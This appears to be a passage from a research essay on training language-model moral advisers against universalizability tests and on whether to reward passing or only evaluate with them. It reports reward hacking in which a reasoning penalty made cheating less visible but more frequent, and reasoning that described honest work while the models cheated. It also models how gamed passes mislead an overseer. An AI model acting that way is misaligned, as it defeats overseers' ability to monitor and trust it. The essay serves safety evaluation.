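|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places (ambiguous cases) | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with the narrator, whichever party that is | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

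The model's verdicts became steadier, but its judgment didn't improve and got slightly worse on the fables. The framing figures are the least certain, because the model scored its own answers. When a larger Gemma model scored the same answers, the rate rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. The two models' scores give very different estimates of how common the problem is, but both show that it grew. Two variants of the training, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the working, also made the verdicts steadier, and they sided with the narrator a little more often than the main version did. These results come from one small model, with a single training run for each variant.

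De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for giving verdicts learns to reach one, and that the easiest premise to base it on is whatever the user has supplied. If the seller writes that the buyer obviously didn't care about the gearbox, such a model may give him firm advice based on that claim, because its reward did not penalize false premises.

### The missing experiment

This study rewarded the model for the quality of its arguments and did not score it on universalizing. The results still bear on universalizability because two of the measures are same-case tests. One changes the order of the options and the other changes which party tells the story, and both changes are morally irrelevant. Training halved the inconsistency caused by option order but barely reduced the inconsistency caused by who tells the story, so a developer who ran only the first test would have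 thought the model had become more principled.

The study can't settle what would happen if passing were itself the goal. A reward for agreement between the two tellings would probably bring the 44.0% down, perhaps by teaching the model a stock answer. No published study seems to have rewarded a model for stating maxims that pass. One could start with three copies of the same adviser:

- The first earns a reward when a maxim it wrote itself passes.
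- The second earns a reward when a maxim that an overseer wrote from its advice passes.
- The third earns rewards at random, as often as the first, to show what training does when the marks carry no information.

Before and after training, all three copies would advise on the same kind of undisputed cases that an overseer would use to estimate error rates. The researchers would count the wrong steps and how many of them passed. If the training works, the first two copies should make fewer wrong steps. If they have only learned to pass, they will make as many wrong steps as before, and more of those will pass. The pass rate rises in both cases, so it can't distinguish between these outcomes. A gap between the first copy and the second would show how much of the rise came from the wording of the maxims.

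### Better wording, worse conduct

Grading a model's stated maxim puts pressure on its stated reasons, and a training run at Google gives some evidence of what such pressure does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning during that run. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to cheating on the task became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheats that the reasoning failed to mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

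This run was small and was not part of training any released model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. Even after the drop, the reasoning still mentioned most of the cheats, so reading it remained useful, though less than before.

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports a similar mismatch between reasoning and behaviour in openly available models. Training included a common penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour, but the models still learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the problem. Neither case involved moral advice, but an adviser that keeps its advice and rewrites its maxim would be doing much the same thing.

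### The error rates after training

In the earlier invented example, 20 of 100 moral steps were wrong. Of the wrong steps, 30% passed the test, as did 85% of the sound ones. Suppose that after training, 90% of the wrong steps pass, but the model makes as many of them as before and nothing changes for the sound ones.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong steps | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Sound steps | 68 | 12 | 80 |
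| Total | 86 | 14 | 100 |

Now 18 of the 86 passes are wrong, or 21%, compared with 8% before training. That is about the rate the overseer would face if she picked steps without testing them at all. The fails have become useless too. Only 2 of the 14 are wrong, so she would expect to find more wrong steps by reading 14 at random. With $a$ as the share of wrong steps that pass and $c$ as the share of sound steps that fail, a pass is evidence in a step's favour only while

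$$a < 1 - c,$$

and here $a$ is 0.90 and $1 - c$ is 0.85.

From the overseer's side, this looks like progress, because the pass rate has gone up from 74% to 86%. If she doesn't know that the error rates have changed, she will expect a share

$$0.30w + 0.85(1 - w) = 0.85 - 0.55w$$

of the steps to pass, where $w$ is the share that are wrong. Partway through training, when 70% of the wrong steps pass, she sees 82 passes in 100 and works out that only about 5% of the steps are wrong. The true figure is still 20%. At 86 passes her sum breaks down, because at the old rates even a perfect adviser would pass only 85% of the time. One extra pass in 100 could be luck, but the same excess over tens of thousands of steps would be a clear sign that the rates had moved.

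But a rise in $a$ doesn't prove that the model is gaming the test. Suppose training leads the model to replace 10 of the 14 wrong steps that the test used to catch with sound ones. Ten wrong steps remain, of which 6 pass, so $a$ has doubled to 60%. But about 7% of the steps that pass are wrong, slightly less than before. The test looks worse because the model makes fewer of the mistakes that the test catches. An overseer therefore has to estimate $w$ as well as $a$, and she can't work out either from the marks alone.

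### Does training for consistency help?

There is evidence on the other side, and the most direct comes from *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 worked examples of one simple game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. The correct answers came from the formula

$$u = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(x, \hat{y}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\pi(x, x),$$

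where $\pi(x, \hat{y})$ is what the player can expect from strategy $x$ if others play as he thinks they will, and $\pi(x, x)$ is what he can expect if the other player uses $x$ too. The second half is the universalizing part.

Some of this carried over to a different problem. When asked about self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more people, the model was equally willing to buy one whoever the passenger was. A second copy, trained on self-interest alone, was less willing when family members were at risk. Describing the moral outlook in a prompt, without training, didn't produce stable behaviour in the games.

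This is a gain in consistency, but whether it is also a gain in judgment depends on whether family ought to count for more, and markers disagree about that. The training also transferred unevenly. In a game about splitting money, the paper describes a Kantian player as one who proposes an unequal split and accepts any offer. The trained model always proposed an equal split and accepted offers only about half the time. The mismatch may be partly because the formula gave universalizing only half the weight. Since the researchers trained the model's choices and not its stated maxims, it could not pass by rewording anything.

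In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Arth Singh (2026) rewarded a larger Gemma model for moral reasoning that another model rated highly. Its choices in moral scenarios then held up much better when a prompt pushed it to drop its values, and a matched random reward had no such effect. But its accuracy on 200 ordinary moral questions fell from 78.0% to 66.5%. Rewarding the model's choices instead of its reasoning led to the same drop, so the drop isn't specific to rewarding reasoning.

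Training may not be necessary. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their untrained model four worked examples, chosen to suit each test, before it answered. It then changed its verdict when the options were reordered only 2.1% of the time and sided with both narrators in 26.8% of conflicts, both far better results than the trained model's. However, it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, and it called 32 of 587 clear-cut dilemmas irresolvable, up from 5. The 26.8% is also close to the 25% expected from coin tosses. Randomly chosen examples also reduced the order effect, to 4.3%, but siding with the narrator rose to 48.8%. Because almost any intervention reduces the order effect, a reduction is poor evidence of better moral judgment.

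These results suggest that training can make a model's choices steadier, sometimes usefully. They don't show that training makes more of the model's verdicts right, and two of the three studies measured a loss in some other respect.

### Reward or evaluation

A developer who still wants to reward passes can make the test harder to game. The simplest defence is for the overseer to write the maxim, so that the model can't pass by choosing a convenient goal or adding coin tosses. But she relies on the model's account, and if it leaves out the price of a sound car, she can easily miss that goal. Training on many thousands of steps would also require a program to write the maxims, and the model could then learn which phrases lead the program to write a harmless one. The Gemma model's frequent use of "must" shows how readily a model learns what its marker rewards.

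Another defence is to score the model on role swaps it has not seen, such as a landlord and tenant if it trained on buyers and sellers. This catches a model that has memorized particular cases, but not one that has learned a general habit of blaming whoever knew more, so the overseer still needs pairs in which the verdict should change. The new cases also have to be hard enough to expose inconsistency. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models gave the same verdict on both versions of at least nine out of ten reworded cases. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, but simple rewording evidently exposes few inconsistencies in these models.

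Testing a model on a different task can reveal more than changing the story in a dilemma. The Gemma model's verdicts on dilemmas became steadier, but when it judged other people's arguments, its preferences changed with the arguments' order 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9%. Whatever consistency it had learned in giving verdicts did not carry over to comparing arguments.

The developer can also keep the test out of training and use it only for evaluation. If passing isn't rewarded, training doesn't directly favour maxims that pass. Dragan and Popa give the accident at Google as an example of why the company doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning, and the same argument applies to maxims.

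Some pressure still affects the results. A developer who trains ten versions of an adviser and releases the one with the highest pass rate has selected for passing, including any passing that comes from clever wording. Rewards for other things can also change the results. Nobody rewarded the Gemma model for ignoring the order of the options, yet its score on that test improved by half while its accuracy on the fables fell. Its working also shrank from 392 words to 265 and shared less of its vocabulary with the answer, although training never acted on the working directly.

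For now, it is still better to use the tests only for evaluation. The possible gain from rewarding passes is uncertain, and the tests would no longer separate wrong steps from sound ones. A developer who wants to train for consistency could reward agreement across role swaps and keep the test of maxims for evaluation, or the reverse. In either case, the overseer should estimate the error rates again after each round of training, using fresh cases with known answers, before she relies on another pass.
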